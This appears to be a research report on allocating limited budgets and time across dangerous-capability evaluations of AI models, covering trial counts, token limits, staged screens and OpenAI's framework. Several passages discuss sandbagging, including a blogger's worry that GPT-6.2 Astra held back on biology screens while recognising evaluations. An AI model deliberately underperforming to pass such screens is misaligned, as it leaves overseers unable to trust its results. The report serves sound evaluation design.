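Jiang and colleagues reduced the 120 episodes to 24 in several ways. One method sampled separately from each risk type, so all five types appeared in every subset, a risk coverage of 1.0. They classed the two models with the lowest overall pass rates, out of five, as "high-risk". Sampling by risk type detected these models with an average score of 0.345, compared with 0.600 for purely random sampling. Twenty-four episodes are probably too few to rank five similar models reliably, whichever risks they represent.

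Jiang and colleagues' method scored 1.0 on both measures and almost perfectly reproduced the full ranking. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method chooses episodes to maximise those two scores and agreement with the full ranking. A simpler rule, which picks the episodes on which the models' results differ most, matched it on all three.

The text also contradicts the results table. According to the text, the Trace-Feature method missed half of the high-risk models, but in the table it has a perfect 1.000 and the 0.500 is listed under Clustering. The text also says that sampling by risk type missed at least one high-risk model in half of the repetitions. The table's 95% interval for that method runs from 0 to 0.50, which implies that it missed at least one of the two high-risk models nearly every time.

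A further test shows the limits of risk coverage more clearly. Jiang and colleagues chose 24 episodes using all but the smallest of the five models, then looked at the smallest model's results. The subset included all five risk types, but 20 of its episodes concerned conflicting information, and each of the other types had only one. On the full benchmark, the smallest model had passed only 1 of the 24 leakage episodes, by far its worst result, yet the subset included just one leakage episode. The model averaged 0.812 on the subset, higher than its 0.775 on the full benchmark. An evaluator who shortens a test this way should set a minimum number of tasks for each risk, because requiring only that each risk appear is too weak.

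### Agent tasks compress less than questions

The largest reductions in this research come from question sets. On MMLU, 1% of the questions predicted the other subjects well, a hundredfold reduction. For agent benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues cite work by Ndzomga (2026) that removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, a 1.8- to 3.3-fold reduction, while largely preserving the ranking of agents. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the two results measure different things.

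Benchmark size is one likely reason. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks, the standard error of its measured success rate is 0.5/√*n* for *n* randomly chosen tasks. Cutting 14,000 questions to 140 removes 99% of them and gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, while cutting 50 agent tasks to 10 removes only 80% but gives a standard error of about 16 points.

Ndzomga's rule for choosing tasks would also be a bad fit for dangerous capabilities. It keeps tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved, because these best distinguish between agents. It therefore drops tasks that almost no agent has solved, which are the ones where a first success would matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

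*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 ways of selecting tasks without past results, using ten agent benchmarks. One of them, category partition, groups tasks by visible features such as type, source and length, and takes one task from each group in turn. For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, 100 tasks chosen this way were enough to estimate the success rate to within 0.8 percentage points, and the cost fell from $225 to $47. This is a favourable example, since category partition had the lowest typical error on only half of the ten benchmarks.

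A different method, in which a language model first judged how difficult each task was, was best at finding failures. On SWE-bench Verified, 53.0% of the tasks selected this way revealed a failure, compared with 27.4% of a random sample. The choice of tasks therefore depends on what the shorter test is for. Representative tasks are suitable for estimating a success rate, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do the hardest task on a list has to keep the hardest tasks, even though the average will then be misleading.

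### Prediction in the example table

In the example with a budget of 100, the best selection included the simulated network (D) and totaled 21, while replacing D with C and E gave 20. Suppose the evaluator now gives partial credit for prediction. If past scores on the vulnerability tasks (C) have a correlation of *r* with scores on the network, C explains a share *r*² of the variance in the network scores, so the evaluator adds 5*r*² to the alternative for the untested network attack. The alternative then totals 20 + 5*r*², which exceeds 21 when *r* is above 0.45.

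With only eight past models, the evaluator could not tell whether D's result was predictable enough to skip D. If their scores gave a correlation of 0.7, the conventional 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.94. Skipping D looks sensible if the true correlation is near 0.94, but if it is near 0, the evaluator has left one of the two most important pathways untested and learned nothing about it. It is therefore safer to assume that the other results don't predict D's, and to keep D.

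These methods are more promising for shortening a single evaluation, because the remaining tasks still test the pathway directly. If the evaluator could remove 44% of the AI research tasks in E, and E's use of the budget fell in proportion from 30 units to 16.8, then A, D, E, F and H would together use 98.8 units and cover a weight of 23, which is 2 more than the best selection with E at full length. The shortened E should get the same mark only if the evaluator has kept enough of the hardest tasks to detect a model that can do them.

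## Deciding how deeply to run each evaluation

Each mark in the coverage table applies to an evaluation run at a stated depth, which the evaluator can change. With the same budget, the evaluator can test more pathways, or test fewer pathways with more trials, longer runs and better elicitation. Depth matters most when the model fails, because a model that fails once might succeed on the next attempt.

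### How many failures rule out a success rate

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a success rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs so many failures that a model with that rate would produce them at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

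Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p* this is close to 3/*p*, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. If the evaluator decides in advance to tolerate one or two successes, the number rises further:

| Success rate to rule out | Trials with no successes | With one success | With two successes |
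|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A run of 59 failures does not show that the model can never succeed. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 59 trials about 55% of the time.

The success rate an evaluation should rule out depends partly on how often an attacker could retry. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, someone who can run it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. That many attempts is realistic for finding software flaws on a private computer, but much less so for laboratory work in which each attempt takes weeks.

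In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this question as a one-sided hypothesis test against a safety threshold. They applied this test to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

### Spreading 600 trials over more pathways

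The formula also gives the upper bound that *n* straight failures support:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

An evaluator with 600 trials and eight pathways can run 75 trials on each. If the model always fails, the upper bound on its success rate for each pathway is about 3.9%. With 20 pathways, each gets only 30 trials, and the bound rises to about 9.5%. The second plan covers more risks but can miss capabilities that the first would probably find.

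The evaluator doesn't have to divide the trials equally. They could run 299 of the 600 trials on the pathway where attackers can retry most easily, which would lower its bound to 1%. The other seven pathways would get 43 trials each, and their bounds would rise from 3.9% to 6.7%.

Testing more pathways also raises the chance of false reassurance. If a model's true rate were exactly at the bound on all eight pathways, each test would have a 5% chance of wrongly ruling that rate out, and the chance of at least one such error would be 34%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of pathways. With 600 trials in total, the bounds then become 6.5% for eight pathways and 18% for 20, so adding pathways loosens the bounds more than it does without the correction.

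### What the calculation assumes

These numbers depend on independent trials, representative tasks and full effort by the model.

Repeated attempts at the same task are often correlated. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) samples the same prompts many times and treats each response as an independent trial, but warns that this is an approximation that can understate uncertainty. Suppose the 75 trials on a pathway are five attempts at each of 15 tasks, and attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, leaving the equivalent of 25 independent trials and raising the bound from 3.9% to about 11%. Using 75 different tasks once each would avoid this problem, but would show little about whether the model could eventually solve any particular task.

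The tasks may also differ from the real activity. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model's score of 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions predicts its score on other questions from that set, but attackers do not draw their problems from it. Running more trials does not fix this mismatch. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of testing whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. Adding exam questions would measure the exam score more precisely, but it would not show whether the model helps the amateur build a weapon.

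If the model is sandbagging, 299 failures are no better evidence of inability than one, so evaluators need separate evidence that the model was trying. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has set out a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk. The template combines test results with evidence that the evaluators guarded against sandbagging and weak elicitation. AISI adds that confidence in such an argument should fall as the results approach a capability threshold.

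### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026, AISI reported on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first to do so.

If the true success rate is 30%, an evaluator who runs only one attempt has a 70% chance of missing the capability. With eight attempts, there is still a 5.8% chance that all of them fail, so the evaluator needs nine to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a success.

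However, ten attempts are too few to establish that the rate is 30%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The evaluator would need 44 attempts if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, but only three if it were at the top.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had earlier given GPT-5.5's result as 2 in 10.) If the two models were equally capable, there would be a 37% chance of a gap at least this wide, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence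 that it was stronger.

Evaluators can learn more from each attempt by recording partial progress. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in the April tests, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. An evaluator with money for only two or three attempts might not see a complete attack but would see the model get most of the way through. That is a good reason to pay for more attempts. The step count is only a warning sign, since the remaining steps may be the hardest.

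The network is also easier to attack than many real ones because it has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, and leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### How long each attempt should run

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in each attempt. This limit can matter more than the number of attempts. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped attempts at 10 million could have run 59 of them, seen them all fail and correctly calculated that the success rate was below 5%. But that figure would apply only to 10-million-token attempts, and an attacker could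 use more tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

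A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours 80% of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that length to roughly 14 hours. The evidence covers only cyber and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

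Extra tokens are much less useful on some tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with five attempts per task under each of two feedback conditions. They compared the success rate at the largest budget that published evaluations typically use with the rate at a larger one:

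| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

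The two large gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. The small gains on the software benchmarks are partly due to budgets that were already large. McFadyen and colleagues also used only one simple set-up, so better scaffolding might have produced gains where they found none.

An evaluator can check whether a budget is large enough by comparing the success rate at the full budget with the rate at half of it. McFadyen and colleagues divide the difference by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, and treat a gain of less than one percentage point as a plateau. If a model succeeds on 40% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 43% within 50 million, the gain is about 10 points per tenfold increase, and the 43% is only a lower bound. The check needs no extra runs, because the evaluator can record when each success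 occurred and calculate the success rate at every smaller budget.

On AISI's set of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, however, reports that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined. But AISI finds that newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

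AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress, because a fixed limit makes models comparable over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. An evaluator deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs a higher limit for at least some attempts.

### What longer attempts cost

At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks many times. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550, while 59 attempts at each would cost nearly $42,000.

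Irregular proposes choosing the token limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A very low limit produces few successes, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the limit where it is lowest.

For dangerous capabilities, that point could be too low. If every attempt uses its full allowance, AISI's illustrative rates imply an average of 40 million tokens per success with the 2-million limit (2 million divided by 5%) and 167 million with the 50-million limit. An evaluator who minimised tokens per success would choose the shorter attempts and report a rate of 5% for a model that could reach 30%. The measure is better suited to estimating what an attack would cost, and it is undefined when the model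 never succeeds.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them all for one long attempt or divide them among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro.

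Short attempts help only if each is long enough to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts began to outperform one long attempt at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, this took at least 23 million. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. For an evaluation like The Last Ones, dividing 100 million tokens into ten attempts would give each 10 million, far below the 30 million that any model has needed. A few long attempts are better there, even though they give a weaker statistical bound.

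Elicitation can also improve without many more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when they did not. Someone writing an exploit can realistically get such feedback by running it, but a novice following a laboratory protocol may wait weeks to learn whether it worked.

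### Stopping when the answer is clear

An evaluator who plans 59 trials and will accept no successes can stop at the first success. If the model's true success rate is 30%, the first success takes about three trials on average. Sequential testing also lets the evaluator stop early when the model keeps failing.

The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator chooses a worrying success rate, such as 10%, and an acceptable one, such as 1%. A running ratio, starting at 1, divides the likelihood of the results under the acceptable rate by their likelihood under the worrying rate. Each failed attempt multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, the evaluator stops and accepts the lower rate if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, or stops and accepts the higher rate if it falls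 to 1/19.

In this example, 31 straight failures are enough to accept the lower rate. One early success offsets about 24 failures, so the evaluator must then continue to 57 trials. Two successes within the first 19 trials end the test in favor of the higher rate. If the true rate is 1%, the test takes about 39 trials on average, compared with 61 for a fixed plan with the same permitted errors. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% with their version when the capability is absent.

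Evaluators have to fix the stopping rule in advance. Suppose an evaluator sees a success, blames a software bug and starts a new batch of 59 trials. A model with a 5% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing all 59 trials in one batch, but a 14% chance of doing so in at least one of three batches. Stopping early saves compute, but it requires running trials one after another or in small batches, which takes more calendar time.

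In the example table, suppose the simulated network (D) uses 4 of its 40 units for set-up and 4 for each of nine attempts, and that one finish demonstrates both capabilities it tests. A model with a 30% success rate finishes within two attempts 51% of the time, and the evaluator can then stop after using at most 12 units. The 28 saved, plus the 3 left over from the budget of 100, are enough to run the AI research tasks (E), which raises the covered weight from 21 to 25. If the model fails all nine times, the evaluator has used the full 40 units and keeps the original selection. Planning only two attempts from the start would always leave enough for E, but would miss this model's capabilities 49% of the time.

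### Moving trials to where failures are likely

Adaptive allocation uses early results to decide which tasks get more trials. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* tests this on 70 airline-service scenarios, in which an AI agent handles bookings, cancellations and payments. Each scenario has an impact score from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an irreversible action. The method keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario, initially based on features such as whether it involves a payment. To choose the next trial, it draws one rate at random from each range, multiplies it by the impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. Scenarios with few trials have wide ranges, so they are still run occasionally.

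The study replayed 824 recorded trials of GPT-4o instead of running new ones. With 50 trials, the method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed evaluator could have found, compared with 25% for spreading the trials evenly. A much simpler rule, which usually picks the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, found 82%. The advantage over spreading trials evenly shrank with larger budgets, and at 700 trials the even spread found 81%.

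The scoring favours adaptive methods because it counts every failed trial, so a method can score well by running the same broken scenario repeatedly. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the first success on a task matters most, and repeat successes mainly refine the estimate of the success rate.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small models 5,694 prompts about safety and generated five responses to each. They trained a classifier on the results to rank the prompts that had produced no failures, then checked the ranking against a separate run of 150 responses per prompt. With each prompt counted only once, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for one model and 18.7% for the other, compared with the 10% expected from random selection.

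For the first model, Qwen 2.5 7B, about 7.5% of responses were unsafe in both runs, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average but far too few to find every prompt that could produce an unsafe response. Some of the hidden failures may be labelling errors, since a human reviewer agreed with the automated judge on only 80% of sampled responses. About three-quarters of the hidden failures were also in the other nine-tenths of the ranked prompts.

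Both studies looked for behavioural failures, such as mishandled bookings and unsafe answers, rather than dangerous capabilities. This matters because adaptive methods use the events they have already found to decide where to look next. If a model has never succeeded at any dangerous task, these methods have no successes to learn from. The airline method also used only 2.8% of its 50 trials on the 24 scenarios that never failed, or one or two trials in total. That is efficient for finding faults, but an evaluator who wants to conclude that a capability is absent needs many trials on the tasks where the model has not succeeded.

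A compromise is to give every pathway a minimum number of trials and allocate only the rest selectively. With 600 trials and eight pathways, running 29 trials on each would use 232 and rule out success rates of 10% or more on any pathway where the model failed every trial. The evaluator could then give the remaining 368 to the pathways where the model came closest to succeeding, judged by partial progress such as the number of steps completed.

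## Ordering the evaluations and fitting them into the time available

An early result can also show that a later evaluation is unnecessary. In staged testing, the evaluator starts with a screen, a small test that any model with the dangerous capability should find easy, and skips the larger evaluation if the model clearly fails. Mougan and colleagues recommend this approach to regulators. It can save most of the resources a trial would need, but only while some models still fail the screen.

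### A screen before an uplift trial

In the example table, the biology questions (A) cost 2 and the uplift trial (B) costs 80. A model that knows little biology is unlikely to help novices in a laboratory, so A can serve as a screen for B. Suppose that 20% of models have the capability, and that A flags 90% of them for the trial. It also raises false alarms, flagging 15% of the models that lack the capability. Out of every 100 models, the results are then:

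| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the capability | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Lack the capability | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| **Total** | **30** | **70** | **100** |

Only 30% of models go on to the trial, so the expected cost per model is

2 + 0.30 × 80 = 26

instead of 80. In exchange, 2% of all models are dangerous and never reach the trial. The risk for a model that the screen has cleared is slightly higher, at 2 in 70, or 2.9%.

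Over 100 models, the screen saves 5,400 units and misses two dangerous models. That is 2,700 units saved per miss, enough to run about 34 trials. An evaluator willing to use more than 2,700 units to avoid missing one dangerous model should not rely on the screen. This calculation assumes that the trial never misses. If the trial finds the capability only 80% of the time, and its misses are unrelated to the screen's, the two stages together find 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of dangerous models.

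A second screen can reduce either the cost or the misses. Suppose it also costs 2, has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, and that the evaluator runs it only when its result could change the decision:

| Rule | Models that get the trial | Expected cost | Dangerous and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial for every model | 100% | 80 | 0% |
| One screen | 30% | 26 | 2% |
| Trial if either of two screens flags the model | 42% | 37 | 0.2% |
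| Trial only if both screens flag the model | 18% | 17 | 3.8% |

Running the trial when either screen flags the model takes 11 more units and can remove nine-tenths of the misses. But two sets of biology questions would probably miss the same models, and the second would then add little safety. The second screen would have to be a different kind of test, such as a few hours with a specialist.

Cutting elicitation on the screen makes staged testing appear to need less of the budget than it does. If weaker prompting means that A flags only 70% of the dangerous models, expected budget use falls from 26 to 22.8, because fewer models go on to the trial. But the share of all models that are dangerous and missed rises from 2% to 6%. The evaluator wouldn't see this in the budget records, because the missed models are never tested again.

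The 90% figure is also very hard to check. The evaluator would have to run the trial on models that the screen had cleared, and would need about 35 such trials, on average, to find one miss. At 80 units each, those trials would take 2,800 units. No developer has enough models to do this, so estimates of a real screen's error rates rest largely on expert judgement.

### When every model passes the screen

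The screen saves money only if it flags fewer than 1 − 2/80, or 97.5%, of the models. If every model does well on the biology questions, the screen provides no information and the evaluator pays for both stages every time. The expected cost is then 2 + 80 = 82, compared with 80 for the trial alone.

The saving shrinks well before that point. Suppose half of all models now have the capability, and the screen flags 98% of those models and 70% of the rest. The screen sends 84% of models to the trial, at an expected cost of 69. Much of the increase comes from false alarms, because models can learn to answer every question about a procedure before they can guide a beginner through it.

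This can also cause a developer to exceed a budget based on average use. A developer that plans to test four models at an average of 26 units each will set aside 104. Four screens and one trial use 88 units, but a second trial brings the total to 168. If the screen flags each model independently with a 30% chance, there is a 35% chance of at least two flags. But results for successive models from one developer are not independent, because once the screen flags one model, it will probably flag its stronger successors.

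The same problem arises within a single release. With a budget of 100 units, the best selection in the example was A, D, F, G and H, which uses 97 units. If A clears the model, the evaluator can argue that B is unnecessary. If A flags the model, adding B brings the total to 177. The evaluator therefore needs to agree in advance where the extra 77 units would come from, or what will happen to the release without them.

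OpenAI's recent documents suggest that some screens have already reached this stage. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but that passing them does not necessarily mean the model has reached it. It adds that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

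SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a screen on which scores have little room left to rise. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested the model with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model scored higher than any SecureBio had tested before on three of four knowledge benchmarks. Such a result cannot clear a model of dangerous capability, and it is weak evidence of how much a novice would gain from using the model.

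One remedy is to screen for a higher threshold. In mid-2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity but ruled out Critical, the level above, because the model could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Failing a hard test could still help rule out the higher threshold. By November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had separate sets of evaluations for High and Critical capability in biology. In cybersecurity, the only set tied to a threshold was for Critical.

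A harder screen may not last long, however. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so the test separated models for about one generation.

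Sandbagging is a particular danger for screens, because testing stops when the model clearly fails. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-6.2's scores on high-level biology tests fell slightly, while OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. He worries that the model may be holding back. The drop could equally be noise, but evaluators should investigate before cancelling a trial because a stronger model did worse on a screen.

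### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI formalised staged testing in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI did this because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and wanted automated tests that could keep up. The company planned to continue expert-led work to confirm that these tests measured the right things.

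OpenAI uses automated tests, or "scalable evaluations", as proxies for a capability threshold. It gives each test an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. Its "deep dives" need more resources and can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations.

Every covered model goes through the scalable evaluations before deployment. OpenAI's staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which can then do one of three things:

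- conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, and recommend safeguards
- conclude that it has not, and recommend no further action
- ask for a deep dive

This differs from the simple screen in two ways. Someone interprets the scores, so a methodological problem can lead to a deep dive even if the model scored below every indicative threshold. The group can also declare a threshold crossed without a deep dive, which avoids running the trial but may impose safeguards on a model that doesn't need them.

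Astra's assessment shows the stages in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model had reached that level. The first conclusion took days and the firmer one took more than three weeks, so a developer that schedules only the automated stage may have no time for the next.

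The indicative threshold determines how many dangerous models the screen misses. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that testing is meant to find an upper bound, which requires a safety buffer that the framework doesn't mention. For example, if the worrying score is 60% and better elicitation might add 15 points, only a model that scores below 45% clearly falls short of it. The objection is sound, although a buffer also causes more false alarms and therefore more deep dives.

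Mougan and colleagues note that the EU's code similarly requires more extensive evaluations depending on the results of "lighter-touch" ones. Under its governance framework, OpenAI uses lighter-touch evaluations between full assessments to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated official report.

### What should trigger another round

An evaluator with a fixed budget also has to decide which changes to a model justify new tests. OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. It gives four examples:

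- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights
- an incremental update, or a smaller model trained from a larger one, with an unexpectedly large increase in capability

The last trigger is partly circular, because OpenAI can notice an unexpected increase only if it has tested the update. Tests that take little time or compute are therefore still useful after they can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold. If a stable score changes after an update, the evaluator has a reason to look further. A saturated test doesn't help here because its score has no room to rise.

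Elicitation can also improve while the model stays the same. OpenAI monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed, but gives no timetable for doing so. Under its governance framework, it does decide every six months whether to update the official reports on its most capable models. It also updates them when it has reason to think the risk has materially changed. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exemption avoids duplicated work, but leaves the old report in place if the new model is delayed.

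Constantin reported a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that may change these rules, but OpenAI's November system card still used the High and Critical levels.

The size of the change could also determine how much access outside evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues suggest that sending prompts and reading outputs may be enough for a minor update. They would add fine-tuning and limited access to the model's internals after a significant jump in capability, and grant full access after a step-change or when the decision to deploy depends on the results. This reserves the most demanding arrangements for the models that need them, but someone must first run enough tests to know which kind of update it is.

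### Why time is a separate budget

Zero Energy shows that money and time can limit an evaluation in different ways. Engadget reports a median of about 15 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, so 12 such runs would cost around $2,000. They would take more than a week one after another, but could all finish within a day on 12 sets of machines. Building the network took five months, and more computing power for the runs could not have shortened that.

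Work that depends on people is equally hard to speed up. With more money, an evaluator running the 16-week laboratory trial described earlier might rent a second laboratory, but would still have to find supervisors, recruit volunteers and wait for cultures to grow. Expert marking is also hard to speed up, because few people are qualified to judge a protocol for making a virus.

Releases can now follow each other faster than these tests can finish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) appeared on 7 October, its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 19 days later on 26 October, and the GPT-6.2 card 22 days after that, on 17 November. The EU's code treats 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most evaluations, which is longer than either gap. If OpenAI kept publishing at this rate, it would release about five more cards during a 16-week trial. Some of these cards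 cover updates or smaller models, which may not need a full round of testing.

To include time in the example, suppose the eight evaluations take the following numbers of working days from start to result. Like the costs, these are invented:

| Evaluation | Cost | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| A: biology questions | 2 | 1 |
| B: uplift trial | 80 | 80 |
| C: vulnerability tasks | 10 | 3 |
| D: simulated network | 40 | 8 |
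| E: AI research tasks | 30 | 10 |
| F: replication | 20 | 5 |
| G: manipulation trial | 15 | 15 |
| H: sabotage | 20 | 6 |

The evaluator has two teams, each of which can run one evaluation at a time. In five working days, the teams can finish only evaluations A, C and F. Outside evaluators had about that long for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These three evaluations cover 10 of the total weight of 30 and use 32 of the 100 budget units, so doubling the budget would not let the teams finish any more.

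In 20 days, the two teams can complete the best selection for a budget of 100, which covers a weight of 21. Hiring a third team and raising the budget to 137 would allow every evaluation except B, raising the weight covered to 25. B would not fit in the 20 days even with a larger budget.

These limits are easy to add to the integer program. The evaluator removes every test that takes longer than the window of *T* days, then requires that the durations *d_j* of the chosen tests fit within the total capacity of the *m* teams:

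Σ_*j* *d_j* *x_j* ≤ *m* × *T*

A selection of tests can satisfy this inequality and still not fit into the available time, because two teams can't split one test between them. The evaluator should therefore check that a workable timetable exists.

### Starting the longest evaluation first

The order of the tests can decide whether the selection fits. Suppose each team takes the shortest remaining test whenever it becomes free. Team 1 does A, then H, and begins the manipulation trial (G) only after seven days, so it finishes on day 22. Starting with the longest works better:

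| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | A, H, G | F, D | Day 22 |
| Longest first | G, A | D, H, F | Day 19 |

Both timetables contain the same tests and need the same staff, but only one meets a 20-day limit.

This rule conflicts with the usual way to save money, which is to run cheap and decisive tests first. Suppose one dangerous result is enough to delay the release and make further tests unnecessary for now. The evaluator then spends least, on average, by starting with the test that has the highest chance of such a result per unit of cost. If D has a 30% chance and E has a 10% chance, running D first costs 40 + 0.7 × 30 = 61 on average, while starting with E costs 30 + 0.9 × 40 = 66. An uplift trial with a 20% chance and a cost of 80 would come after both, even though it takes the longest.

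Evaluators can often resolve the conflict by starting only the slow and inexpensive part. Suppose that 10 of the uplift trial's 80 units go on ethical approval and recruitment. If the evaluator begins these at once and pays for the laboratory work only when the screen flags the model, the expected cost is

2 + 10 + 0.30 × 70 = 33

That is 7 units more than waiting for the screen, but it could save several weeks if the trial goes ahead. The extra units can be worth spending even if the trial does not go ahead.

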